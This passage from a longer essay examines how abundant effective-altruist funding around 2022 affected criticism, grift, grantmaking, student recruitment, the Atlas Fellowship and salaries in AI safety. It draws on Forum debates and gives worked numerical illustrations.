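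The Future Fund's regranting programme was the main practical attempt to spread funding decisions among more people. MathiasKB was excited about it but felt "slightly queasy" that the fund's way of choosing regrantors might reproduce the biases of existing grantmakers. *Doing EA Better*, a January 2023 post by about ten anonymous members of the movement, makes the same objection more firmly, pointing out that the fund chose the regrantors, most of whom shared the movement's usual views, and still had to approve their grants. Since staff screened the grants mainly for harm and conflicts of interest, the choice of regrantors probably mattered more than the approval. With more people searching, regranting probably found some projects that the fund's team of four would have missed, but it did much less to correct assumptions that the regrantors and the team all shared.

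### Criticising a funder

Funding can discourage people from publishing their views even if it doesn't change those views. Rosenfeld expected that people living on effective altruist money would find it harder to write a post like his, because they might feel hypocritical or disloyal to their funders. He proposed that funders state clearly that grants didn't depend on agreement.

*Doing EA Better* acknowledges that prominent funders said they valued a range of opinions and meant it, but its contributors still didn't feel safe enough to sign their names. They had seen few grants go to people who challenged the movement's basic ideas, and had heard grantmakers dismiss scientific work because the researchers were not "value-aligned", which the contributors took to mean loyal to a particular set of views. Because the funders knew each other well, an applicant who upset one might lose the chance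 of money from all of them. The paper concludes that it was rational for someone with an unwelcome idea to put it aside.

Outsiders could see the grants but not all the applications, so the scarcity of funded critics might mean that few applied or that their proposals were weak. The post's best evidence concerns *Democratising Risk*, a paper by Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticised the movement's approach to existential risk. Cremer and Kemp reported losing "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. According to *Doing EA Better*, several senior figures in the field tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend powerful funders. If that is accurate, the funders did not need to threaten anybody, because other researchers guessed what would annoy them and acted on the guess.

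Universities and the press might normally provide criticism from people with nothing to lose. Cremer (2023) pointed out in *How effective altruists ignored risk* that the same donors had funded academic institutes, think tanks and journalism, including the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and Vox's Future Perfect. She thought spreading ideas this way would eventually damage rigour and fairness, because it weakened institutional barriers that usually limit favours and biases.

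Defenders could answer that the movement paid people to criticise it. In 2022 it held a "red-teaming" contest with prizes for finding faults in effective altruist ideas and organisations. One entry, *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. It won nothing, which proves little because most contest entries lose. Its warning looked much better after Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. But the author had chosen a pseudonym before the judging for fear of damaging their career, and the offer of a prize hadn't removed that fear.

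Suppose a critic who lives on a $60,000 grant has a one-in-ten chance of winning $10,000 in a criticism contest, and thinks a harsh essay would raise the chance of losing the grant by five percentage points. The chance at the prize is worth $1,000 on average, but the expected loss is $3,000 in the first year alone. The contest makes criticism worthwhile for people who don't depend on the funder, and for people whose criticism is unlikely to upset anyone. Both groups may well have useful things to say, but the funder still hasn't answered the objection that its own grantees are afraid to speak. Longer grants that it couldn't easily withdraw would do more for them.

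*Doing EA Better* also distinguishes "shallow" criticism, which proposes adjustments in the movement's own language, from "deep" criticism, which attacks its fundamental assumptions or its prominent figures. It argues that effective altruists love the first kind and resist the second. This is partly right, but the distinction can protect a bad argument. When readers reject a deep criticism because it is wrong, the critic may find it more comfortable to believe they rejected it because it threatened their careers.

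The response to Rosenfeld's post was evidence that the movement was willing to read complaints about money from a named author. The post received a score of 568, and a commenter congratulated him on writing the most upvoted post in the Forum's history. Peter Wildeford passed it on to people at FTX, Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and CEA. But Rosenfeld supported most of the spending and didn't accuse anyone by name. Upvoting criticism is also much safer than writing it. Readers heavily downvoted a comment elsewhere that gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, and its author eventually deleted it.

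### Whether reasoning in the movement got worse

By early 2023, many members were saying that the movement's "epistemics" (how well a person or group forms beliefs) had declined. The evidence was poor. *EA culture is special* cites several popular posts expressing the same feeling, and two stories. In one, a group allegedly took its students to expensive restaurants and nightclubs in London when they were supposed to be at a conference. In the other, someone lied about their role in a university group to seek money from FTX. These are stories of waste and dishonesty, and neither shows a sincere person reasoning badly because of money.

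One commenter on that post offered a different explanation for any decline. The commenter argued that a few friends can easily tell each other they were wrong, but that this is much harder once hundreds of people believe the analysis and some of their jobs depend on it. The commenter asked which important question the movement's consensus had changed on in the past year. This would be a fair test of whether a community is open-minded, though people in a young field might also change their minds often because their first answers were careless.

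*Smuggled assumptions in "declining epistemic quality"* challenges the whole complaint. Its author thought people who talked about decline were assuming that they could easily tell who reasoned well and that good reasoners would mostly agree. To the author, the complaint sounded like a polite way of calling newcomers stupid. But the post concedes that the quality of discussion had gone down, so the argument was mostly about who was to blame and what to do.

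A commenter whom the post had quoted objected that intelligence was irrelevant. The commenter suggested that if one group of people joined a physics department and an equally clever group joined a multi-level marketing company, the two would soon reason very differently because the norms are different. The commenter complained that members now discussed how things would look on Twitter and neglected basic cost-benefit estimates. Another participant thought members were reluctant to name the posts or people they considered bad, which left everyone arguing about a general trend that nobody could check.

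Even if discussion did get worse, these explanations suggest that rapid growth and anxiety about publicity contributed at least as much as grants did. Testing Rosenfeld's claim required comparing people's beliefs before and after they received money, or comparing similar people who did and didn't receive it, and nobody in the dispute made either comparison. FTX's collapse created a possible test. If grants had been sustaining people's belief in longtermism, those who lost Future Fund money should have become more doubtful than similar people funded by Open Philanthropy. The results would still have been difficult to interpret, because people who had lost their income to a fraud had other reasons to reconsider their beliefs.

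## Grant-seekers, grift and the loss of trust

The student in Rosenfeld's example was sincere. CitizenTen's *The Vultures Are Circling*, posted a few days before Rosenfeld's essay, was about people who weren't.

CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds receiving more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with grants of six or seven figures. They defended these grants and generally wanted more, because they thought most institutions were too afraid of risk. But people online were telling each other that they had got money by pretending to care about a cause, or that they planned to pretend because $10,000 would help them do something else. CitizenTen had heard of chat servers devoted to gaming applications, and thought prizes like the Atlas Fellowship's $50,000 scholarship, which came with no conditions, would remove any hesitation about cheating.

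CitizenTen saw this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. When few people know about the grants, an applicant who talks fluently about AI risk has probably read about it out of interest. Once people know that fluent talk brings in money, some will learn to talk that way without being interested in the subject.

CitizenTen rejected the three most obvious remedies. If funders backed only safer projects, they would become as cautious as everyone else and miss the rare great successes. If they tested applicants' loyalty to effective altruist ideas, independent thinkers would leave, and the community would get worse at questioning its own views. Funding fewer young people would waste talent, CitizenTen argued, citing Alexander Hamilton, who was running a business at 16. CitizenTen offered no alternative but hoped someone would find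 one while the problem was small.

When commenters asked for evidence, CitizenTen replied that they had "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to", and that such behaviour was not yet common. They also agreed that writing about easy money could attract more people who wanted it. The post is therefore weak evidence about what applicants were doing in 2022. By December 2025, when jenn quoted it at length in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, nobody had counted the insincere applicants. But CitizenTen predicted that more bad applicants would get through however good the interviews were, and simple arithmetic supports that prediction.

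### How a change in applicants changes the grants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fund whose reviewers approve half of the sincere applicants and a fifth of the insincere ones.

| | 5% of applicants insincere | 30% of applicants insincere |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere applicants | 950 | 700 |
| Insincere applicants | 50 | 300 |
| Grants to sincere applicants | 475 | 350 |
| Grants to insincere applicants | 10 | 60 |
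| Insincere share of grants | about 2% | about 15% |

The reviewers are equally good at telling sincere applicants from insincere ones in both columns. If they were stricter with everyone and halved both approval rates, the insincere share of grants would still be about 15%, and 175 sincere people would lose their funding. To get that share back to 2% without turning away more sincere applicants, they would have to cut the approval rate for insincere ones from 20% to about 2.5%.

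A jump from 5% to 30% is large, though. If the same 950 sincere people kept applying, the number of insincere applicants would have to rise from 50 to about 400. The harm from the extra bad grants is also uncertain. Yitz, commenting on MacAskill's post about the funding situation, argued that few people would run off with the money, because they could do it only once. Yitz thought most untrustworthy grantees would just achieve little, which a movement with more money than it could spend could afford. ThomasWoodside replied that a bad grantee can easily do worse than nothing, for instance by competing with a better project or interfering clumsily in policy.

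### Kuhn's case that grift takes over

Ben Kuhn thought the main danger of grift was that it would spread and stop people in the movement from seeing which projects were good. He expected this to do far more damage than the wasted money. Losing half of all funding to grift would halve the results, which is a fairly small loss in a field where the best projects may do hundreds of times more good than ordinary ones.

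He based his model on large companies, drawing on *Moral Mazes*, a study of corporate managers. Managers who care about the company's goals will sometimes put them ahead of a promotion, so over many rounds, those who care only about promotion rise faster. These careerists prefer predictable colleagues and try to push out honest managers, who might do something surprising or dangerous to them. Senior managers get most of their information from the people directly below them, who can hold back anything that makes them look bad, so a well-meaning boss with the power to fire a bad manager may never learn of a reason to do it.

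Kuhn gave the example of a friend's employer, a well-known company where one group was so badly run that almost everyone who had to work with it considered it incompetent. When the group's manager came up for promotion, several senior people outside the group signed a memo saying it would be a disaster. The company refused the promotion but approved it at the next opportunity because the manager and some allies had fed the decision-maker bad information.

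Kuhn expected much the same in effective altruism. Grifters will tend to get more money and power because they put all their effort into getting them, while everyone else also has to do the work. They will prefer to work with other grifters, who are less likely to expose them. Sincere people will find the atmosphere unpleasant and leave, which raises the grifters' share further. Kuhn concluded that, unless the movement acts to prevent this, the stable result is close to 100% grift.

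Whether this follows depends on how quickly the movement catches grifters. Suppose there is one grifter for every 19 sincere members, and that this ratio grows by 25% a year as grifters get ahead and sincere people leave. Grifters would make up about half of the movement after 13 years and about 95% after 26. But if members also caught and expelled a quarter of the grifters every year, the ratio would shrink by about 6% a year. In this example, grifters take over only if the movement expels fewer than one in five of them each year.

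Kuhn had reason to think detection of grift was poor. He could recall the community expelling only one grifter, the organisation Intentional Insights, and exposing it had taken an enormous amount of other people's time. His evidence that grift was already growing was weaker. Several people had told him they had heard others say that a few right words would get you free things. He had also met someone with substantial funding who admitted that their project hardly served the donors' stated aims, though Kuhn expected it to do a lot of good anyway. This suggests that some donors were easy to exploit, but it is little evidence about whether exploiters were gaining power.

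There is some testimony that sincere people felt like leaving. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) remembers being on the verge of quitting the movement about six months before FTX collapsed, when others seemed energised by the money and he "felt kind of gross". But he was reacting to the money and to falling standards in general, and did not mention being outmanoeuvred by grifters.

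One reply to Kuhn was that people might win a first grant by using the right words, but had to show results to get another. Someone else asked for examples of AI safety organisations that had lost funding for lack of results, and got one name and a remark that other cases weren't public. MacAskill had acknowledged the general problem that bad nonprofits often survive when an unprofitable company would close. He admired No Lean Season, an anti-poverty programme that closed after a randomised trial found it did less good than its founders had hoped and after it had to end its work with a partner organisation. AI safety groups seldom undergo a trial like that. They report papers, events and people trained, all of which a careerist can produce, so the need to renew grants probably removes idle grantees more reliably than careerists.

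If a careerist produces something valuable, their motive may not matter. The journalist Matthew Yglesias suggested in the comments that if members of Congress backed a good pandemic bill only to get donors' money, the bill would still pass. Larks replied that this was ordinary commerce, in which a customer doesn't need the pizza seller to care about their health as long as the toppings are right. Grift would be a politician giving the speech donors wanted and then voting as before. A donor can check a vote in Congress much more easily than a claim to have made AI safer.

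Another commenter thought grift might reach perhaps 25% of spending but not 100%, because colleagues and funders would notice and a serious swindler could make more money elsewhere. RedStateBlueState made a similar argument under MacAskill's post, saying that effective altruist funders were more sceptical than almost any others. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, answered that most charitable grants require people to accept very low salaries, and that effective altruism was probably the best-known community willing to pay well for projects whose value was hard to see from outside. A professional swindler may go elsewhere, but a new graduate who wants a good salary and an impressive title has fewer options, and CitizenTen was mostly worried about people like that.

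Several readers objected to dividing the movement into grifters and everyone else, since almost nobody thinks of themselves as a grifter. One commenter described people who start out honest, have a project fail, find that they can still look successful by being slightly dishonest, and keep doing so. Another worried less about impostors than about the tenth of effective altruists who were best at networking. A friend had joked to this commenter that a few weeks of mingling in Oxford would do more to promote European Union policy as a cause than spending the same time writing on the Forum. The commenter hoped this was false and refused to try it, but noted that someone with fewer scruples would, and would end up with more influence. This version of Kuhn's argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to lie. It is also much milder, since the people who get ahead still share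 most of the movement's aims.

One commenter argued that too little money causes the same problem. A technology company that hires only the very best performers in its interviews may end up with people who looked up the questions and rehearsed the answers, whereas honest candidates can get in without rehearsing if it hires anyone solid. The commenter praised CEEALAR, a residence where effective altruists could live and work on their projects. It accepted most applicants but gave them vegan food, little money and a room in an unfashionable town. That might attract people who wanted to do nothing, but it offered little to the ambitious, and residents would find it harder to deceive a housemate than a funder. If this is right, people are tempted to fake when grants are large and hard to win, and a fund could reduce that temptation by giving more people smaller grants.

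### A market for lemons

Habryka raised a similar worry in an internal memo that he posted under MacAskill's essay. He thought the biggest risk of abundant money was that it would reward people for deceiving each other and attract others more willing to do so. He feared the movement was becoming "a market for lemons".

The phrase comes from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which a lemon is a bad car. Suppose half the cars for sale are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth $4,000. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers can't tell, so they offer the average, $7,000. An owner who wants at least $8,000 for a sound car won't sell at that price. As the sound cars disappear, buyers realise that most of the remaining cars are lemons and offer only $4,000. The sound cars go unsold, even though buyers would happily have paid what their owners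 wanted.

In a movement, the hidden quality is a person's motives, and trust takes the place of money. A grantmaker who can't tell who is sincere will treat everyone with the same caution. Sincere people with other options may leave rather than put up with the forms and the suspicion, while people who came for the money tolerate both. The remaining applicants then deserve less trust than before, so the grantmaker becomes even more cautious.

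Habryka compared effective altruism to a start-up, where a few people build up trust through ten-hour conversations in the early years, then use it up once there are too many colleagues for that. He thought that until recently, someone who came to the movement's main conference had almost certainly come because they shared its hopes, but that by the following year nobody could be confident of that. He found it plausible that within five years, many of the movement's leaders would each have somebody whose full-time job was getting money, power or status out of them, using flowcharts of their preferences and interests. He believed this already happened around almost every well-known billionaire. Academics in competitive fields told him that 25% to 75% of their lunch conversation was about impressing committees and getting positions.

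He noticed that he had also begun asking which plans could absorb all the money instead of which were most likely to work, and he thought this had made him worse at solving the problem. He concluded, very tentatively, that the shift to large-scale spending wasn't worth it.

Some readers thought he was describing ordinary life in any large organisation. Rob Mitchell, who worked at Greenpeace, said it now had a mix of true believers and people who only partly shared its aims. It had lost some activists to more radical groups but had far more political influence than in its early days. He also said impersonal selection could be fairer to people outside the founders' circle of friends. Patrick Gruban was glad to see applicants study their funders, as when a health charity changes how it works to collect the evidence GiveWell asks for. This works well when the funder asks for evidence of lives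 saved, but less well when grantmakers rely on personal impressions, such as those formed at parties.

MaxRa pointed out that a bigger movement also has more people to hold the long conversations. At the growth rates Todd had estimated, there were five to ten existing members for each newcomer, which should have been enough for ordinary friendships to form. This would not have helped grantmakers much, since there were only a few of them and everyone who wanted money wanted to talk to them.

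Sellers of good used cars can offer a warranty, which is a costly signal. ThomasWoodside suggested looking for a similar signal in people, such as whether they had asked their families to donate to charity instead of buying them birthday presents before there was money in altruism. He joked that this would work until Silicon Valley parents started coaching their children from the age of eight. He thought the movement would mostly have to rely less on trust and more on accomplishments. A comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* makes a more specific proposal, "proof of novel work", which would require applicants to show something useful they had already done on the problem that others hadn't. A pretender would then have to do some of the work just to apply. But the requirement would also shut out people who need the grant before they can begin, and CitizenTen particularly wanted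 to keep funding them.

### What one AI safety fund rewarded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, mostly for work on AI risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, first helped allocate its grants in 2021 and published a long account of what applicants should do to get one. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), after taking part four times, he wrote that the early sections of that account still seemed highly relevant.

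Six evaluators, including Habryka, divided $9.6 million in the 2021 round. For each organisation, an evaluator entered the value of its first dollar, the most money it could use, and how the value of each additional dollar changed between those points. Software then cycled through the evaluators, assigning $1,000 each time to the organisation that evaluator valued most at the margin, until the money ran out.

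Mowshowitz's advice to anyone who simply wanted funding began with applying and asking for a lot. Asking for a lot helped because, by default, the evaluators' curves had the value of each additional dollar fall in a straight line from the first useful dollar to the last. Suppose two organisations are equally good, but one can use $100,000 and the other says it can use $1 million. If the evaluator stops giving when the next dollar is worth 40% of the first, the first organisation gets $60,000 and the second gets $600,000. Evaluators could bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they hadn't come close to fully correcting it.

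Applicants also did better if they had a story of impact that fitted an existing category, knew insiders but not so well that the insiders had to recuse themselves, avoided anything that made people uncomfortable, and weren't caught lying. One organisation got less money because it hadn't corrected a faulty calculation of its impact. Mowshowitz was inclined to forgive this, partly because he thought the grant system had put it under pressure to make such claims.

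There was so much money for so few known projects that any one evaluator, deciding alone, would have returned a substantial part of it. It was therefore mostly enough for an applicant to persuade one evaluator that a grant was better than nothing, even if other applicants were better. The evaluators made some six- and seven-figure grants with remarkably little investigation because they had no time for more. Mowshowitz worried that the evaluators would end up rewarding people for their skill at seeking money.

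His account is better evidence than the stories about chat servers because he saw the decisions being made, but he was a declared critic of effective altruism and was describing a single round. He found that a sincere organisation that followed the incentives would exaggerate its plans, stay close to insiders and avoid odd ideas, so from outside it would look much like one that only wanted the money. He did not find many impostors. The hopeless applications were easy to spot, and he praised his fellow evaluators for their honesty.

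By 2026, good projects were no longer scarce, and Mowshowitz would happily have given away far more money than the round had available. But the shortage of time was worse, as evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or less than nine minutes each. Mowshowitz spent considerably longer and still felt that the process was breaking down, though he thought the fund was unusually good at getting people not to game it and at shutting out those who tried.

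### Habryka's answer in 2026

Habryka has become more pessimistic about philanthropy in general. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, he called it one of the most cursed games in existence. He said rich people are too busy to check what happens to their money, so they have to find someone they can trust with most of their wealth. He expected many employees of the AI company Anthropic who were about to start donating to feel burned within a year or two. He blamed the advisers as much as the applicants, and predicted donors would discover that nobody had shown them the stranger proposals, for fear of putting them off or annoying another funder. He also doubted that anyone should be a full-time grantmaker, because people who only give out money lose touch with the work they are judging.

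As AI fortunes grow, others have raised similar concerns. *We Don’t Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* warns that researchers will "safety-wash" their work to attract the new money, and blames a system that relies on reputation and grantmakers' discretion.

In July, Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced a funding platform meant to require less trust. He wrote that when giving away millions, the vast majority of philanthropists fall for grifters, confidence games or "plain bureaucratic conformity". Evaluators, many of whom work in the field, rank the applications and argue about them in front of donors. Donors can read every application and almost every evaluation, see exactly where their money would go, and pull out before the end if they aren't impressed. No evaluator can veto another's choice. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million.

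In 2022 he had wanted to protect the trust among people who joined before there was money, and he now wants to let strangers check each other's reasoning. This deals better with bad advisers than with dishonest applicants, whom the evaluators still have to detect. Evaluators also receive 2% of the money they direct, so one who persuades donors to give $2 million earns $40,000. This gives evaluators a reason to impress donors, just as applicants have a reason to impress evaluators. Mowshowitz, who agreed to evaluate in the first round, worried that the role might make it harder for him to get honest information from the people around him. That hadn't happened at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but he planned to watch for it.

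## Student groups and careers in AI safety

AI safety had few researchers and no established profession to hire from, so its donors paid to bring in students. A student's first contact was often an "intro fellowship", a weekly reading group on effective altruist ideas. Those who wanted more could apply for conferences and retreats, and funders would cover their flights and rooms. Students who ran the local group could be paid for it, usually by an Open Philanthropy programme for university organisers and sometimes by the Centre for Effective Altruism.

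Many of these trips were to Berkeley, California, where Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, ran shared offices for people working on AI risk. The offices, which Lightcone has since closed, cost about $3 million to run, according to the Forum discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. Lightcone also borrowed about $16 million from Jaan Tallinn to buy the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down local hotel.

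Rosenfeld had worried about how such offers would affect a first-year student's beliefs, while Theo Hawking was more concerned about which first-years would stay.

### Alice, Bob and the number of recruits

CEA loosely measured the success of student groups by the number of "highly engaged" effective altruists they produced. Hawking thought this was a reasonable outcome to want but a bad target. The people who decided to expand student groups had pictured a larger movement that was also good at reasoning and working together, but by the time the plan reached an organiser with one year of university experience, the goal was only to make other people enthusiastic.

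Hawking imagined two students at their first session. Alice has argued with communists and crypto enthusiasts, and expects people with prepared material to have points she can't answer on the spot. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the organisers thank her, don't really reply, and keep building on them. Bob arrived at university feeling aimless and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do with his life. The arguments amaze him, and he has no idea how he would tell if they were wrong. An organiser who hopes to produce ten engaged members this year will probably spend the next free hour with Bob. Hawking accepted that this might be the right choice in any one case, but feared that the movement would gradually become "more Bob than Alice".

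Fast growth speeds this up. Suppose a movement of 1,000 people has equal numbers of Alices and Bobs, but three-quarters of each year's recruits are Bobs. If the movement grows by 10% a year, Bobs make up 56% of it after three years. If it doubles every year, they make up 72%, and half of all members have joined in the past year. Some of those newcomers will already be running groups, and they will tend to copy the methods that recruited them.

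Hawking cited a survey in which the movement's leaders ranked technical AI skills below five other kinds of talent, including government expertise, management and the ability to work out what matters most. Hawking thought people with that last ability would find flaws in arguments and be slow to join.

Most of the evidence came from Hawking's friends. One had raised objections in the first session of an intro fellowship and was treated much as Alice was. Others hated the idea of organisers reading from prepared scripts, or recording details of conversations in a customer database without asking. As a student, Hawking had avoided the local group after people said it wanted to trick them into signing away their future income. An organiser in Cambridge added that about ten groups of three, or 1% to 2% of the people passing through, had called effective altruism a cult while still within earshot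 after leaving its stall at a freshers' fair.

Another commenter didn't want the movement to give up useful tools because of "a few sarcastic teenagers". They also called Alice and Bob speculation, since anyone could just as easily invent a sceptical Cindy who likes the stall and an aimless Dennis who joins some other society. The second point is fair, although Hawking's friend was a real person who had behaved like Alice.

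Hawking acknowledged that the argument is weakest for AI safety. Hawking thought one person working on AI safety was worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who found it important but wouldn't change careers. In government, by contrast, a hundred sympathetic civil servants who would take a phone call might be worth more than one committed member. A group that recruits for AI safety may therefore be right to look for people who will commit fully.

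Hawking still thought such a group should worry about losing Alice. A few AI safety researchers have far more impact than the rest, and Hawking believed that those few all reason unusually well, so a group that gave up careful thinkers to attract more people could be "trading the best for the worst". Hawking didn't show that scripts and databases had put off anyone that capable. Some of them would probably find the field through a book or LessWrong, even if their local group annoyed them.

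### Whether organisers were chasing a number

James, of the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, agreed with all of Hawking's specific advice but doubted the diagnosis. He thought most group leaders could spare only several hours a week, found the work stressful, and talked to people like Bob because it was easier. He hadn't got the impression that leaders were trying hard to raise CEA's numbers, and most groups seemed to him too small and chaotic to optimise for anything. If he was right, the groups needed more resources so that someone had time to talk to people like Alice.

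The two explanations, overwork and the target, differ on what more money would do. If organisers were overworked, paying them for more hours should have brought in more sceptics, but if the target was the problem, they would have used the extra hours to find more students who were easy to persuade.

An account by hbesceli, who managed CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021, later supported Hawking. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) wrote that CEA had judged those grants mainly by case studies of members who went on to get potentially impactful jobs. Organisers often gave members one-to-one careers advice, and a member's decision could affect whether the organiser got more funding. hbesceli would be very wary of sending students to a university careers adviser who worked on those terms. But hbesceli couldn't say exactly what effect the arrangement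 had, and many volunteers who ran student groups may never have thought about it.

*Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena*, a Forum post from December 2022, objects to this kind of intuitive argument. It points out that most economists believed for decades that the minimum wage raised unemployment, even though they had enormous amounts of data. Claims about how student groups affect people's reasoning rest only on a plausible story and observations of a few friends.

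The author had run a university group for two years and avoided mentioning animal welfare in first conversations because it reliably put people off. More people then came to events, and the author wanted systematic evidence of harm before giving up that clear benefit.

A commenter replied that organisers never hear from the people they lose, and asked whether the author was equally sceptical that student groups did any good, given that most educational programmes have little or no effect. The question is a good one, because continuing with whatever attracts high attendance also relies on intuition. Hawking had suggested learning more cheaply by offering pizza to people who had dropped out of an intro fellowship in return for their reasons.

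### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship tried to reach people before university. Jonas Vollmer and two co-founders announced it in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022), which offered a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme to about 100 students aged 14 to 19 from around the world. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund had each given Atlas $5 million by July, according to the EA Forum's entry *Atlas Fellowship*. A tweet of 29 March, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *For high schoolers* (2022), called the project "extremely exciting" and gave first-round applicants a deadline of 10 April. Atlas also offered $500 to anyone who nominated a successful applicant.

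Atlas's founders argued that too few talented people were working on many of the world's problems, while many were stuck in school, for example taking up rowing to get into Harvard. Atlas was meant to give students the money and confidence to start on something important. Open Philanthropy said its grant was part of its effort to increase the number of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks.

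CitizenTen had complained that the scholarship came with no conditions, but a commenter in *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* pointed out that Atlas described it differently. In its published terms, Atlas asked fellows to treat the money as "professional development funding", for things like travel, textbooks, tuition and unpaid internships. It kept each award in a trust fund until the fellow turned 18. The fellow could then choose to receive it all in one payment, so the conditions probably wouldn't have discouraged somebody who only wanted the money.

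The longest public argument about Atlas took place in February 2023, under the post *Atlas Fellowship: why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each?* Its author had applied unsuccessfully to Atlas but had attended SPARC, an older free programme that also taught reasoning skills to gifted teenagers. The author estimated that each Atlas fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000, including teaching and venues. That looks about right, since the first two grants totalled $10 million and Atlas had 111 fellows in 2022, or about $90,000 per fellow if it spent everything that year.

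The author also asked why Atlas had offered $50,000 if $25,000 would have attracted 80% to 90% of the same people. If the smaller award had brought in 85 of 100 fellows, their scholarships would have cost about $2.1 million, compared with $5 million for all 100 at the larger amount. Atlas would therefore have paid about $2.9 million more to get the last 15 fellows, or more than $190,000 each.

Several fellows replied that the money was useful in itself and not merely bait. Most large scholarships must be spent on tuition, but this one could pay for research, travel or a year out. One fellow whose parents could afford college was considering a gap year at a company that might not pay. Another had won a place at Cambridge and expected to owe about $150,000 after a degree at a top university, even with the Atlas money. Vollmer had polled the fellows, and of the 50 to 60 who replied, seven said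 their parents were paying for everything and nine already had full scholarships. Another 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans. A commenter pointed out that students had a reason to say this if they thought Atlas might offer them one.

A fellow who later worked for Atlas defended its selection process. Applicants had to analyse an essay on AI risk and construct a counterargument, and the fellow argued that the size of the prize made them do it properly. On this account, Atlas was paying people to behave like Alice. The fellow thought there were fewer than 500 full-time researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so even a few recruits could matter, but expected it to take five to ten years to find out whether they did.

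Part of the thread was about a coffee table. The author had heard that Atlas spent $10,000 on it, but it seems to have cost about $2,200. Habryka explained that the table had a magnetic ball that drew patterns in sand in the middle, and that Lightcone had bought it from Atlas at the listing price because Vollmer found Atlas's purchase excessive.

Open Philanthropy made two further grants, of $1.8 million and $2 million, and Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 for 2023. Vollmer announced that the programme was closing in the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023). He had wanted to take hundreds of students a year, but funders were now unlikely to support this. The programme had helped fellows start ambitious projects, though less than he had hoped. He and other staff also expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

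Atlas could answer its critics by comparing applicants from before and after it cut the scholarship by $40,000. If those in 2023 were as good as those in 2022, the extra money hadn't attracted better people. Vollmer's letter mentions a thorough evaluation of the programme's impact but gives no figures.

### Salaries in AI safety

Salaries gave graduates a similar incentive. In March 2022, a commenter on *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* noted that Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals, had only just raised its executive director's pay to about $94,000. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was advertising several mid-level jobs at $100,000 to $170,000. The commenter feared that people willing to work on any cause would still tend to choose the higher salary, and that other causes would lose staff they badly needed.

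Like Larks, defenders of high pay saw it as a signal of where the movement needed people. AI safety organisations were also competing for staff with technology companies, which paid more than the employers most charities competed with.

One commenter thought the dispute came from two different ideas of the movement's purpose. If it was a support network for people who already cared deeply about the world's problems, high salaries made little sense, because committed members would give the extra money away and the pay might attract people who didn't care. If it was a professional effort to recruit everyone else, its jobs should pay as well as hedge funds do. The commenter valued both but leaned towards the second, and wanted to be able to recommend these jobs to college acquaintances who felt pressure to earn a lot. Another member objected that many committed people would keep most of a higher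 salary.

Pay was a poor signal of impact because organisations set it according to how easily they could raise money. Nobody had compared the director of Animal Charity Evaluators with a mid-level researcher at Redwood and decided that the researcher did more good. A member who worked on both longtermist and other causes noticed that longtermist funders told them not to worry about cost-effectiveness if spending more would help them grow faster, while other funders were more frugal. The member's example was paying twice as much for 105% of the benefit.

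In that example, the first half of the money buys 100 units of benefit and the second half buys five. Spending the second half makes sense only if every other use for it would do less than a twentieth as much good per dollar as the original project. A funder with a large enough overhang might believe this. If the overhang disappeared, the organisation would be left with salaries it could justify only when money was plentiful.

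Other members worried that higher salaries would increase the amount a new organisation must raise before hiring anyone, which could discourage founders. One commenter thought there was a good chance the movement would end up paying significantly more for exactly the same work. The case for paying market rates is much stronger for engineers with offers from Google than for student organisers, since most students who run college clubs are unpaid.

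### The hotel in Berkeley

In September 2022, a researcher who writes as Sam described on LessWrong how it felt to receive this money. Sam had left a climate start-up and spent about a year living cheaply, sometimes sleeping in fields around Oxford, while deciding whether AI safety was a serious field. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, then gave Sam £40,000 for six months of research, exactly the amount requested. The post, *My emotional reaction to the current funding situation*, also describes a free community-building retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people were writing plans on a whiteboard for spending the "effectively-infinite" money they could ask for. Sam couldn't stand it, crossed the road, and had a beer with some homeless people in their tarpaulin shelter.

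Sam had a research grant and had never felt "so obliged, so unpressured". If the research produced nothing by Christmas, the worst that could happen was that Sam wouldn't get another grant. Sam thought the fund would probably have paid 20% more, and years of saving small amounts suddenly seemed pointless.

Most of the trouble came from a detail about the Rose Garden Inn, where Sam had stayed. The price posted inside the door of Sam's room was $500 a night, and Sam wrote that the community had afterwards bought the whole hotel. Habryka replied that rooms there had gone for as little as $70 during the pandemic, and that Lightcone might be buying the hotel but hadn't done so yet. Another commenter explained that the price on the door is a "rack rate", which nobody pays. Sam corrected the post.

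A critic accused Sam of insinuating something scandalous without checking it, and asked what Sam was comparing the grant with. A doctoral student who produces nothing also faces no punishment beyond leaving the programme, and new employees at Google or Facebook often regret having been so frugal before. These are good comparisons, but Google doesn't describe its salaries to employees as charity. Another reader thought the experience was so jarring because it mixed talk of altruism with luxury.

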